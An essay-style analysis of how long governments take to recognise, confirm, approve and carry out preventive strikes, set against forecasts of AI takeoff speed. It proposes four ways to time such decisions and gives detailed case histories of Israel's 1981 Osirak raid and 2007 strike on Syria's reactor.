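# How long governments take to decide on and carry out preventive strikes, and whether an AI takeoff would leave them time

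## Preventive strikes, AI takeoff and how a decision is timed

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability, made when the rival is not about to attack. The best-known example is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Iraq had no nuclear weapons then, but Israel's government acted because it feared Iraq might build them in the following years. Several writers on AI policy think a government might see a rival's AI programme the same way if the programme seemed likely to give the rival overwhelming power.

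Whether such a strike could come in time is a separate question from whether anyone would want it. Governments have taken years to decide on and carry out some preventive strikes, while AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months. Comparing the two requires a fixed way to measure how long a government takes, because the same decision can look slow or fast depending on when you start counting.

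### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A pre-emptive strike responds to a nearer danger than a preventive one, because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. The standard case is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. The political scientist Karl Mueller distinguishes the two kinds of attack by motive in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A state pre-empts to strike before its adversary does, and attacks preventively because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. Mueller adds that pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually is not.

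Many writers use "pre-emptive" for both pre-emptive and preventive strikes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could use an intelligence explosion, in which AI itself dramatically speeds up AI progress, to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might take "preemptive action" against that state. Strictly speaking, that action would be preventive, since nobody in their scenario is about to attack.

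The distinction also affects timing. When a state pre-empts, the enemy's preparations set the deadline, which may be hours or days away. A preventive attacker has to estimate when the rival's capability will exist or become too well protected to destroy. Such estimates can be disputed, and leaders who dislike the choice can put it off for a long time.

Most of the historical cases involve nuclear facilities. The political scientist Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Bomb programmes invite this kind of attack because they take years, depend on a few large buildings that cannot move, and would greatly change the balance between two enemies if they succeeded. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked them,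 so Israel could delay each programme by destroying a single site. Fuhrmann notes that Iran's programme had many sites, which made a raid less likely to achieve much.

Fuhrmann finds that a nuclear programme looks especially threatening when the state building the bomb has an authoritarian government or a history of violent conflict with the state considering a strike. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps tested explanations of this kind on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found that perceived threat mattered, and that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers in the way earlier scholars had supposed. But Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials held back from bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation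 abroad.

Most attacks on nuclear sites happened during wars that were already under way. Good Authority, a political science website, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, though its count predates the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. The peacetime cases are more useful for studying speed, because a government at war has already decided to use force against its enemy, and a reactor is one more target. Iran, for example, showed no interest in 1977 when Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear infrastructure, but its aircraft bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1980, within days of Iraq invading Iran. A government that feared a rival's AI would probably start from peace, so it would have to decide whether to go to war as well as what to strike.

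### AI takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, marks the start at an AI that fully automates software engineering. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adopts the group's markers and cites its estimate of 1.5 years for the whole period at full speed. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rest on AI doing AI research. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They call the resulting acceleration an intelligence explosion. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could support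 the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Several frictions work against an explosion: improvements get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Forecasters who agree about the direction of AI progress still disagree about its speed, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats as one of the main points dividing their positions.

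A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer effectively resist the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the leader must be able to hold that position indefinitely. People who think AI could confer such an advantage point to new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and influence operations better than any human staff could run. They also think a small lead might be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because that might be the gap between roughly human-level and substantially superhuman systems. Patell and Guest are doubtful that AI could confer a decisive advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical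 conditions would have to hold at once. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people, is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-organised nuclear forces. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, and disconnect its launch systems from outside networks.

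### Why a threatened state might consider force

A government can act on the fear of such an advantage even if the advantage is impossible. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts when they consider an attack, and he regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to an AGI race. Patell and Guest describe the most extreme form of this fear, in which foreign governments expect the leading country to use its AI to threaten their survival. Governments that believed this might risk nuclear war to stop that country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have resorted to preventive war before because they feared a rival's decisive advantage in power.

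Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI) by threatening to sabotage such projects. With the United States as the leader and China as the threatened state, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that it would take hostile action that set American AI back by at least six months. The chance of both is therefore about 42 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement. The hostile actions include cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which Delaney thinks far more likely than missile strikes, so the 42 per cent should not be read as the chance of a bombing raid.

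*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, allows for narrowly targeted airstrikes once all diplomacy has failed. The treaty is meant to guard against superintelligence itself, whoever builds it, so a state might strike under it without fearing its rival's ambitions.

Other analysts think war over AI is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability low in absolute terms and think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Rendall and colleagues, despite their warning, also give reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would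 become more likely if it were evident that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. But a RAND researcher, in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

These doubts make it less likely that a government would want to strike. It is still unclear whether a government that did want to could do so within the window between the first usable warning of a rival's takeoff and the point at which a strike would no longer prevent a decisive strategic advantage. Neither the start nor the end of that window is exact. Delaney observes that what matters is how far one country is ahead of another, which changes gradually, and that there is no discrete superintelligence threshold that a country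 could win by crossing a week before its rival.

### The stages of a decision

The decision cycle is the whole course from recognising a danger to carrying out a strike. It has five stages.

Recognition starts with the first evidence that a rival may be building something dangerous and ends when the officials responsible treat it as a possible threat. Confirmation is the search for proof, and it ends when the country's leaders accept that the danger is real. During planning, military staffs turn the idea of an attack into an operation that forces can carry out, which may mean buying weapons and rehearsing. Some of this work may already exist as a contingency plan, which staffs write and keep up to date before anyone decides to use it.

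Approval covers the leaders' deliberations and any consultation they think they need with ministers, legislators or allies. It includes both approval in principle, when the leaders decide that a strike should happen but the date is still open, and the final order, after which forces strike unless someone recalls them. Execution runs from the final order to the strike.

Confirmation is the hardest stage to put a date on, because there is often no day on which the evidence becomes conclusive. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, criticises intelligence services for sorting warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Using the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Copple argues that this habit gives policymakers a false sense of security and is a poor basis for planning. If that is right, the date of confirmation depends partly on how much proof a government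 demands, so two governments with the same evidence could confirm the same threat a year apart.

### Four clocks

All four useful measurements end at the strike. One starts at the first evidence, one at confirmation, one at approval in principle, and one at the final order.

An invented case shows how far apart they can be. On 3 March of year 1, a satellite belonging to country A photographs a large excavation in country B, and an analyst files the picture with a note. In September of year 2 the air force, with no instruction from the cabinet, begins to plan how it would attack the site. On 1 September of year 4, the intelligence chiefs conclude from photographs taken inside the building that it holds a reactor suited to making weapons material, and the prime minister accepts this. The air force finishes its preparations a year later. On 23 December of year 5 the cabinet votes for a strike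 and leaves the date to the prime minister, who gives the final order on 1 March of year 6. Aircraft destroy the reactor on 3 March.

| Clock | Length in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence to strike | 5 years | The whole course, including the time in which nobody understood the evidence |
| Confirmation to strike | 18 months | How long leaders who accept the danger take to act on it |
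| Approval in principle to strike | About 10 weeks | How long a government that has made up its mind waits or needs to prepare |
| Final order to strike | 2 days | How quickly ready forces can carry out an instruction |

A historian who starts from the satellite photograph can write that country A took five years to act, while a minister who was present on 1 March can say that it took two days. Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of about 900. Someone could therefore use the five-year figure to argue that governments are too slow for an AI takeoff, or the two-day figure to argue that they are fast enough.

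How long a government would need depends on how much it had already done when the window opened. A government that had never taken a rival's AI seriously would have most of the five years' work ahead of it, even if it tried to move faster. One that already had proof, a rehearsed plan and a cabinet vote would need only the last two days. The shorter times leave out the long preparation that came first, so it is a mistake to quote two days as the time an unprepared government would need to carry out a strike.

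The clocks also record how long a government took, which may be much longer than it needed. Country A's leaders may have spent most of the 18 months on diplomacy, or waiting for an election to pass, because they believed the reactor would not start up until the summer of year 6. With a six-week deadline, they might have moved faster or failed to decide at all. A historical interval is therefore weak evidence of the shortest time possible, unless the leaders were in a hurry.

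### Errors in dating a decision

Memoirs are a common but risky source for these dates. Leaders writing years later know how things turned out, and they can easily compress months of meetings into one scene in which they decide. They may also claim to have made up their minds early, when the cabinet was still undecided. Fuhrmann draws on George W. Bush's memoir to explain why the United States turned down Israel's request in 2007 to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush recalled judging that the raid would be militarily simple but would cause "severe blowback". This is much better evidence of how Bush later explained the refusal than of when he decided, since the request came by telephone and he may have settled on an answer well before the call.

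Leaks to journalists come sooner than memoirs, but the people who leak usually want something. An official who hopes to frighten a rival into concessions has reason to say that leaders have already decided to strike. An opponent of the strike may tell reporters that the plan isn't ready. After a successful strike, officials may describe long and careful preparation or a reluctant last-minute choice, whichever makes the government look better. A government that wants surprise may even leak that it has postponed a decision it has already made. A leaked date for a decision is more trustworthy when it matches records from the time, or accounts from people who had the opposite interest.

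Participants also use the word "decision" for several acts that happen on different days. In the invented case, the cabinet's vote and the prime minister's order are ten weeks apart, and a newspaper might date country A's decision to attack from either. Fuhrmann writes that Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, and that the government called off the raid at the "last minute". If that approval counts as the decision, India decided on a strike but never carried it out. Cases like this have no end date, so an average of completed strikes leaves them out and describes only governments that went through with the attack.

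Another mistake is to add up stages that overlapped. In the example, recognition and confirmation together took 42 months, planning took 36, and approval took 18, counted from when the prime minister accepted the evidence to the final order. These add up to 96 months, or eight years, but the whole process took five years. The air force did two of its three years of planning before the prime minister accepted that there was a threat, and the third while the cabinet was still debating. Putting every stage on one calendar and measuring between dates avoids this error. The calendar also shows which stages overlapped, and so where a government in more of a hurry could have saved time.

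## The Osirak raid, 1976 to 1981

The Israeli air force destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had ordered the attack two days earlier. His cabinet had approved it in principle in October 1980, and Israeli intelligence had been following Iraq's search for a reactor since late 1974. For most of the time between late 1974 and the raid, Israel had no aircraft that could comfortably make the flight.

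### The reactor deal and the attempts to stop it

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type France had used to make plutonium for its own bombs. Rafael Ofek, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, recounts in Israel Defense's *Operation Opera* that France refused but offered a large research reactor. The two countries signed a framework agreement in late 1975. The contract followed in 1976, according to Bennett Ramberg in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. The reactor was to run on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, and one load, about 12 kilograms, was nearly enough for a bomb. Iraq accepted international inspections and French management of the reactor until 1989.

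Israel objected before the deal was complete. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2004) dates the first protest it records to April 1975, when Israel's foreign minister raised the matter in Paris. Ford, a US air force major, drew on Shlomo Nakdimon's history *First Strike* and on interviews with retired Israeli officers. He lists Israeli approaches to France, Italy, West Germany, Iran and the United States, which continued into 1981 but did not stop the project. France would not even replace the weapons-grade fuel with less enriched fuel, because Iraq had not agreed to it.

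In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor's core in a French warehouse, days before it was due to leave for Iraq. French investigators suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Uri Sadot's article in *Reviewing Begin's Decision to Bomb Iraq's Nuclear Facility* (Begin Center Diary, 2013) attributes the attack to a sabotage campaign that Begin started after his cabinet decided that diplomacy could achieve no more.

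Accounts differ on how long the explosion delayed the reactor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) puts the delay at six months, while Time's *Attack*, written soon after the raid, puts it at two years. Ofek adds that Israel sent messages to Saddam Hussein to prolong the delay, and that Iraq hesitated before letting France repair the core.

### Planning before the aircraft existed

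Ford dates the planning from 1977, when the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, asked the air force commander, David Ivry, to study and practise an attack on a target about as far away as Baghdad. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates tentative planning from 1978, and Time reports that Israel began assembling a file on the site in the winter of 1979. The three dates may all be right, since a study of range would come before a plan to attack a particular building.

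Distance was the main obstacle. Israel's F-4 fighter-bombers could barely reach the reactor, and tests suggested they would have to refuel over hostile territory. Ivry thought the mission very risky but possible. The F-16 could make the trip without refuelling, but Israel did not expect to receive any until 1982. Then the Iranian revolution ended an American sale of F-16s to Iran, and Israel took the aircraft instead. The first arrived in July 1980. On the original schedule, they would have arrived after the reactor was due to start.

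Israel Defense credits the sabotage of 1979 with holding the reactor back until the new aircraft were ready. Whether that is right depends on how long the sabotage delayed the reactor. If the delay was two years, the reactor might otherwise have started in mid-1979, a year before the first F-16 landed in Israel. If it was six months, the reactor would have started around the beginning of 1981 without the sabotage, and Israel would still have had about half a year to use the F-16s before then.

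Weizman chose an air strike in early 1980, after the military had rejected a commando raid, but then suspended the operation. He resigned on 18 May 1980 after serious disagreements with Begin, who took over the defence ministry himself and told the air force to resume its preparations. Weizman's opposition held up the plan for a few months at most, and probably did not delay the raid itself, because the F-16s had not yet arrived.

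### The cabinet split of October 1980

By the autumn Israeli intelligence was reporting that Iraq might be able to make two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Begin put the question of a raid to his security cabinet on 14 October. Ramberg names the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb, whether a raid would work and how much political harm it would do. Yadin, the interior minister Yosef Burg and the education minister Zevulun Hammer also feared that a raid would damage relations with the United States. Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, and the foreign minister, Yitzhak Shamir, supported Begin.

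Ford, following Nakdimon, describes two meetings. At the first, Begin favoured a strike but wanted more talks with French and American diplomats. Israel's ambassador in Washington then told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Later that month Begin called an emergency meeting and urged ministers to adopt a "decision in principle" to destroy the reactor. The vote was 10 to 6 by one account. In some other retellings, Begin settles the matter at a single meeting by vowing that there will be no second Holocaust, and the ministers fall silent.

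Sadot dates the decision later. He writes that an intelligence committee found in January 1981 that sabotage no longer delayed Iraq enough, and that this led to the final choice to strike. But ministers had already approved the raid by then and set at least one date for it, so the finding more likely removed a reason for waiting.

### Five dates

Time counted five dates for the attack, including the one on which it took place.

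| Date set | What happened | Time to the next date | Cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | War between Iraq and Iran had driven most French technicians away, and Israel assumed that work would stop indefinitely | About 3 months | Events |
| February 1981 | Yadin repeated his objections | About 1 month | Deliberation |
| March 1981 | Israel called off the raid for undisclosed reasons | About 2 months | Unknown |
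| May 1981 | The opposition leader, Shimon Peres, appealed to Begin | 3 to 4 weeks | Deliberation |
| 7 June 1981 | Aircraft destroyed the reactor | | |

The November postponement probably did Israel little harm. Iraq could not finish the reactor without the French, so the danger had paused as well.

Yadin's objection in February is the only one from inside the cabinet known to have postponed a planned strike date. In May a ministerial committee authorised Begin to choose the day himself, which should have ended the delays, but Peres, his rival in the coming election, then wrote him a secret letter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Peres asked him to wait for the French election because François Mitterrand, the likely winner, had promised to remove the reactor's military potential.

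The magazine gives the cancelled date as 17 May. The website Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source, gives 8 May and reports that the pilots were in their aircraft when the letter came. France elected Mitterrand on 10 May, so a plea to wait for the vote fits the earlier date better, unless Peres meant that Israel should wait for Mitterrand to take office. Peres's appeal delayed the raid by 21 or 30 days, depending on which date is right. The delay gained nothing, because Mitterrand decided he had to honour the contract.

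Known opposition therefore accounts for about two of the seven and a half months between the cabinet's approval and the raid. The war accounts for about three, and two more have no public explanation. These figures are rough because Time gives only the month for most of the dates.

Each postponement also gave the plan more time to leak. On 22 May Weizman, who thought the raid "adventurist", told an opposition member of parliament about it. Ford cites an estimate that 80 to 100 people knew in advance that Israel meant to destroy the reactor.

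### The deadline

In the autumn of 1980 Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start operating between July and November 1981. Around the time of Weizman's leak, Begin's office received two further reports that Iraq could start it as early as the first week of July. Begin wanted to act before then because he believed that bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, later disputed this. Aircraft could still have hit the reactor after it started, but a strike then would have done much more harm to Israel's reputation and perhaps to Iraqi civilians, and Begin treated the start-up as his deadline.

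Begin also faced an election on 30 June. Peres had been leading in the polls, and Begin believed that Peres would never order the raid. Ford concludes that domestic politics was Begin's main motive. The timing of the cabinet's approval counts against this, because ministers backed the strike in October 1980 and set the first date for the following month, when the election was not due until November 1981. The election may still help explain why Begin allowed no delay beyond early June. The reactor was expected to start within about a week of the vote, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more to him.

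Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, took a middle view in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981), a secret cable he sent to Washington two days after the raid. He wrote that electoral considerations "were not totally absent", but he found Begin's claim of a very narrow window credible for anyone who considered an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years an unacceptable risk. As he understood it, American officials shared Israel's view that the reactor was almost ready and needed only more fuel.

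### What outsiders knew

The cable is also the best evidence of how much warning other governments had. On 17 July 1980 Begin asked Lewis to his home and spent the whole meeting on Iraq's reactor. Lewis told Washington that Israel might act alone, possibly with an air strike, within six months. He was right about what Israel would do, but the raid came almost eleven months after the meeting, and a government relying on his forecast would have expected it by mid-January.

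Lewis brought Begin a reassuring American reply in August, and Begin answered that Israel did not intend to rely on promises. On 29 September the embassy reported hints that Israel was tempted to strike under cover of the Iran–Iraq war. Two Iranian aircraft attacked the site the next day and did little damage. Lewis came to believe that Israel had planned its own strike and shelved it because the Iranians attacked first and the foreign technicians fled. *Time* gives much the same reason for the cancellation in November, so Lewis may have been right about the reason but wrong about the month. If his date was correct, Israel was ready to strike before its cabinet had approved anything.

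In December Lewis told Begin that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build a bomb, although Iraq's programme was larger than it appeared to need. He advised Washington to keep briefing Begin every two or three months and to inform the incoming Reagan administration, but neither happened. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* concludes that Reagan's staff lost or dismissed Lewis's reports, and that Begin probably took the silence that followed as consent. The raid caught the administration completely off guard.

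Iraq had warnings too. On 20 July 1980 the *Boston Globe* discussed a possible Israeli air strike, and five days later Iraq's ambassador in Paris publicly accused Israel of planning one. But these public warnings were more than ten months old when the aircraft arrived, and none had included a date for the attack. The gunners guarding the reactor were at supper with their radars switched off.

### The four clocks

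| Clock | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence to strike | Iraq's approach to France, late 1974 | About 6½ years |
| Confirmation to strike | Sabotage of the core, April 1979 | About 26 months |
| Approval in principle to strike | Cabinet meetings of October 1980 | 31 to 34 weeks |
| Final order to strike | Begin's order of 5 June 1981 | 2 days |

Counting from the 1976 contract would shorten the first clock to about five years. The confirmation clock has no certain start, but April 1979 is a reasonable choice, because a government is unlikely to blow up a reactor core in France over a danger it doubts. Begin's appeal to Lewis in July 1980 is a clearer sign, and starting there would give a little under eleven months. Saguy still doubted in October 1980 that Iraq could build a weapon, so by a strict standard Israel struck without finishing the confirmation stage.

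The third clock overstates how long Israel needed. The first date set for the raid was in November, no more than seven weeks after the meeting of 14 October, so the government evidently thought it could go from approval to attack in that time. It could do so only because planning had begun three years earlier and the pilots had started practising before the vote. The pilots would have had less training by November than they had by June, so a raid then might have gone less well.

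### Whether the raid slowed Iraq down

The raid destroyed the reactor, which Iraq never rebuilt, and killed about ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Ford estimates that it gave Israel at least five to ten years without an Iraqi nuclear threat. Amos Yadlin, who flew on the raid and so is not a neutral judge of it, argues in *The Begin Doctrine* (2018) that Israel's strikes on Iraq and later Syria delayed both countries' nuclear programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have.

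Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses newer Iraqi sources and reaches a less favourable conclusion. It finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Ramberg describes the earlier effort as disorganised and thinks Osirak was unlikely to have supplied material for a weapon while French staff and international inspectors were watching it.

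France had also secretly taken technical measures to make the reactor and its fuel harder to use for weapons, such as irradiating the fuel in advance. French officials told Washington about these measures, according to American documents published by the National Security Archive. The introduction to the documents appears in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). It is unclear whether anyone told Israel. If nobody did, Israel's ministers voted in October 1980 without knowing about measures that bore directly on Saguy's doubts.

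Begin was right, however, that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. Ramberg notes that in private meetings between 1978 and 1981 Saddam repeatedly said he needed them to confront Israel. He might have started a secret programme even if the reactor had survived, so it is hard to say how much of the later effort the raid caused. Israel had acted in time to destroy the reactor, but the programme that followed was much harder to find. American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War missed significant parts of it, which international inspectors then had to destroy.

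## The strike on Syria's reactor, 2007

Syria built its reactor in secret, so Israel had far less time to deal with it than with Iraq's. The Mossad obtained proof in early March 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September, 182 days after the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, saw the evidence. In between, Olmert asked the United States to bomb the reactor. American intelligence agencies agreed that the building was a reactor, but President George W. Bush declined.

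### From suspicion to proof

The reactor stood in the desert of north-eastern Syria, near the Euphrates. American analysts saw the building long before they knew what it was. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA at the time of the strike, told Ynetnews (*Ex-CIA director*) that they found the site in 2004 and labelled it "enigmatic". Vice President Dick Cheney had also been asking for years about visits to Syria by North Korean nuclear officials. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, write that analysts knew of reports of these visits but had no hard evidence of nuclear cooperation. All three served in the Bush administration and took part in its deliberations.

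Israel noticed the building in the summer of 2006. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) draws on interviews with Olmert and with Amos Yadlin, a veteran of the Osirak raid who headed military intelligence at the time. By 1 November, Yadlin's staff thought the site probably had a nuclear purpose. Meir Dagan, the director of the Mossad, disagreed because he thought Syria lacked the expertise to build a reactor, let alone build one without Israel finding out. Yadlin persisted, and four months later Olmert authorised the Mossad to break into the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief, who was in Vienna for a meeting.

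The computer held about three dozen colour photographs from inside the building. They showed North Korean workers and a reactor much like North Korea's own at Yongbyon, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012). Makovsky dates Dagan's briefing of Olmert to 8 March, while Wertman dates it to 13 March. Olmert had a small team of experts check the find. They agreed that the building was a reactor and advised him to destroy it without delay.

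Israel therefore took much longer to recognize that Syria was building a reactor than to confirm it, and recognizing a threat may be hard with AI as well. Several senior intelligence figures regarded the missed years of construction as Israel's worst intelligence failure since the Yom Kippur War, according to a *Haaretz* article excerpted in BICOM's *Comment and Opinion*.

| Date in 2007 | Israel | United States |
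|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Dagan shows Olmert the evidence | |
| Late March | Planning begins | |
| 18 April | The defence minister tells his American counterpart | Robert Gates, the defence secretary, learns of the reactor |
| Early June | The armed forces report that they are ready | The CIA is checking the evidence |
| 17 June | | Bush hears his advisers' arguments |
| 18 June | Ehud Barak starts work as defence minister and asks for new plans | |
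| 19 June | Olmert presses Bush in Washington | Bush promises an answer |
| 13 July | Olmert replies that Israel will act | Bush declines to strike |
| 1 and 8 August | The security cabinet argues over timing | |
| 5 September | The security cabinet votes to strike | |
| 6 September | Aircraft destroy the reactor | Olmert telephones Bush with the news |

### What set the deadline

Olmert decided almost at once that Israel could not tolerate the reactor. How long he could wait depended on when it would start running, because Israel's atomic energy commission estimated that bombing a running reactor would contaminate the Euphrates and endanger millions of people.

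Nobody knew when the reactor would start up. The Israeli military recommended a strike by September or October at the latest, partly so that any war with Syria would come before winter. Olmert told Bush the reactor had to be destroyed by late August or early September. In mid-June, experts told Barak that about three months remained. American intelligence officials later said the reactor could have started at any time, although weeks or months of further testing were likely (Arms Control Wonk, *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar*, 2011).

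In early June Israeli ministers learned that Syria was building two channels to carry cooling water from the river to the reactor and back. By the end of August the army had soil samples from the site with traces of uranium, which suggested that start-up was close.

A leak could have brought the deadline forward. If Syria had found out that Israel knew about the reactor, it could have sent air defences to the site or put civilians there. Elliott Abrams, who handled the Middle East on Bush's National Security Council, worried that Syria would open a kindergarten next to the reactor.

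### Deciding in small groups

From late March, Olmert met most Fridays with the defence minister, the chief of staff and the heads of the intelligence services, all of whom signed a secrecy agreement. He also briefed Israel's former prime ministers, one at a time. He told Washington before he told his own security cabinet, because he thought a dozen or more ministers were more likely to leak than a few American officials.

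Dagan took the photographs to Washington soon after Gates heard the news. Abrams (2013), in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, dates the visit to mid-May, but Hayden remembers it as April. Abrams and two colleagues had also written in 2011 that the evidence emerged in April.

Bush told Hayden to be sure and to prevent leaks. These instructions conflicted, since checking the evidence thoroughly meant telling more people. Hayden gave the material to two separate teams who had known nothing about the reactor. Zenko describes their work in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. One was a private analyst with a security clearance, who saw the pictures without learning where the building was and identified it within a few days as a North Korean reactor. The other was a group of CIA analysts with orders to prove that it was something else. After about a week, their best alternative explanation was that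 the building was a fake reactor.

Other experts checked the photographs for forgery and compared them with satellite images. Each of the two outside reviews took a week or less, but according to a later cable from Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, the whole American effort took months. The Americans spent part of that time gathering new intelligence.

A handful of officials worked out Bush's options. They met under dull names such as "the study group", and Abrams collected their papers afterwards. By September about 2,000 people knew of the reactor, Doran writes in *Red Light, Green Light*, his review of Yaakov Katz's history of the strike. Nothing reached the press before the attack. Secrecy spared Bush and Olmert a public debate, and Congress did not get a full briefing until April 2008. But the people who knew still disagreed, and in Israel they argued for most of the summer.

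### The options before Bush

On 17 June Bush met his senior advisers in the White House residence. Hayden had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years. He had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because the CIA had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel nor a team designing a bomb. He personally believed that the reactor was for weapons, and could think of no other use for it.

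The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bush that an American air strike would not be much of a military challenge. The CIA's deputy director thought sabotage was unlikely to work. The diplomatic option was to reveal the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), demand inspections, and go to the UN Security Council if Syria refused. Cheney argued for an American strike, but when Bush asked whether anyone agreed with Cheney, nobody raised a hand. Abrams wanted Israel to carry out the strike. Gates and Rice favoured diplomacy, and Gates also wanted to warn Israel that an attack would put its whole relationship with the United States at risk.

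Olmert made his case to Bush in person two days later. Katz reports in *Book excerpt* that Bush raised the missing weapons team, which would normally build a warhead for a missile. Olmert replied that Syria would not need a missile, since the United States had dropped its atomic bombs from aircraft. He added that the team might be hidden inside a Syrian research centre. His first point showed that Syria could use a simpler weapon, but neither point was evidence that Syria was making one.

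Bush chose diplomacy at a second meeting on 12 July and telephoned Olmert the next morning.

### Conflicting memories of the refusal

Abrams, who was in the Oval Office during the call, remembers Olmert answering immediately that Israel could not accept the decision and would act itself. He disputes Bush's memoir, in which Olmert says, "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound." But TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* summarizes the memoir and places this request in a call soon after Bush received the intelligence. Wertman also describes an earlier call. Bush and Abrams may be remembering different conversations.

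They also disagree about whether Bush gave his consent. Olmert says Bush told him that the United States would not get in Israel's way. Abrams writes that Israel neither sought nor received a green light. Lobe (2014), *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007*, quotes an extract from Gates's memoir in which Gates refers to Bush's "green light" but also complains that Israel attacked after the Americans had asked it not to. Both could be true if Bush began the call by urging restraint and gave way when Olmert refused.

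The most serious discrepancy is over the date of Bush's refusal. The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* summarises a television report that cited Abrams as a witness and put the refusal on 6 September, the day of the strike. Abrams himself dates it to July, both in his article and in remarks excerpted in Daily Alert's *Abrams* (2012). The September date is almost certainly wrong, because Israel's cabinet voted on 5 September and the aircraft struck soon after midnight. It would mean that Israel struck within hours of the refusal, when the strike actually came 55 days later.

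### Why the same evidence produced a yes and a no

Olmert considered a Syrian reactor that could make plutonium reason enough to attack, but Bush wanted proof of a complete weapons programme. He told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless US intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". He also concluded from Hayden's briefing that the danger was not imminent. Imminent danger is the test for a pre-emptive strike, and almost no preventive strike could meet it.

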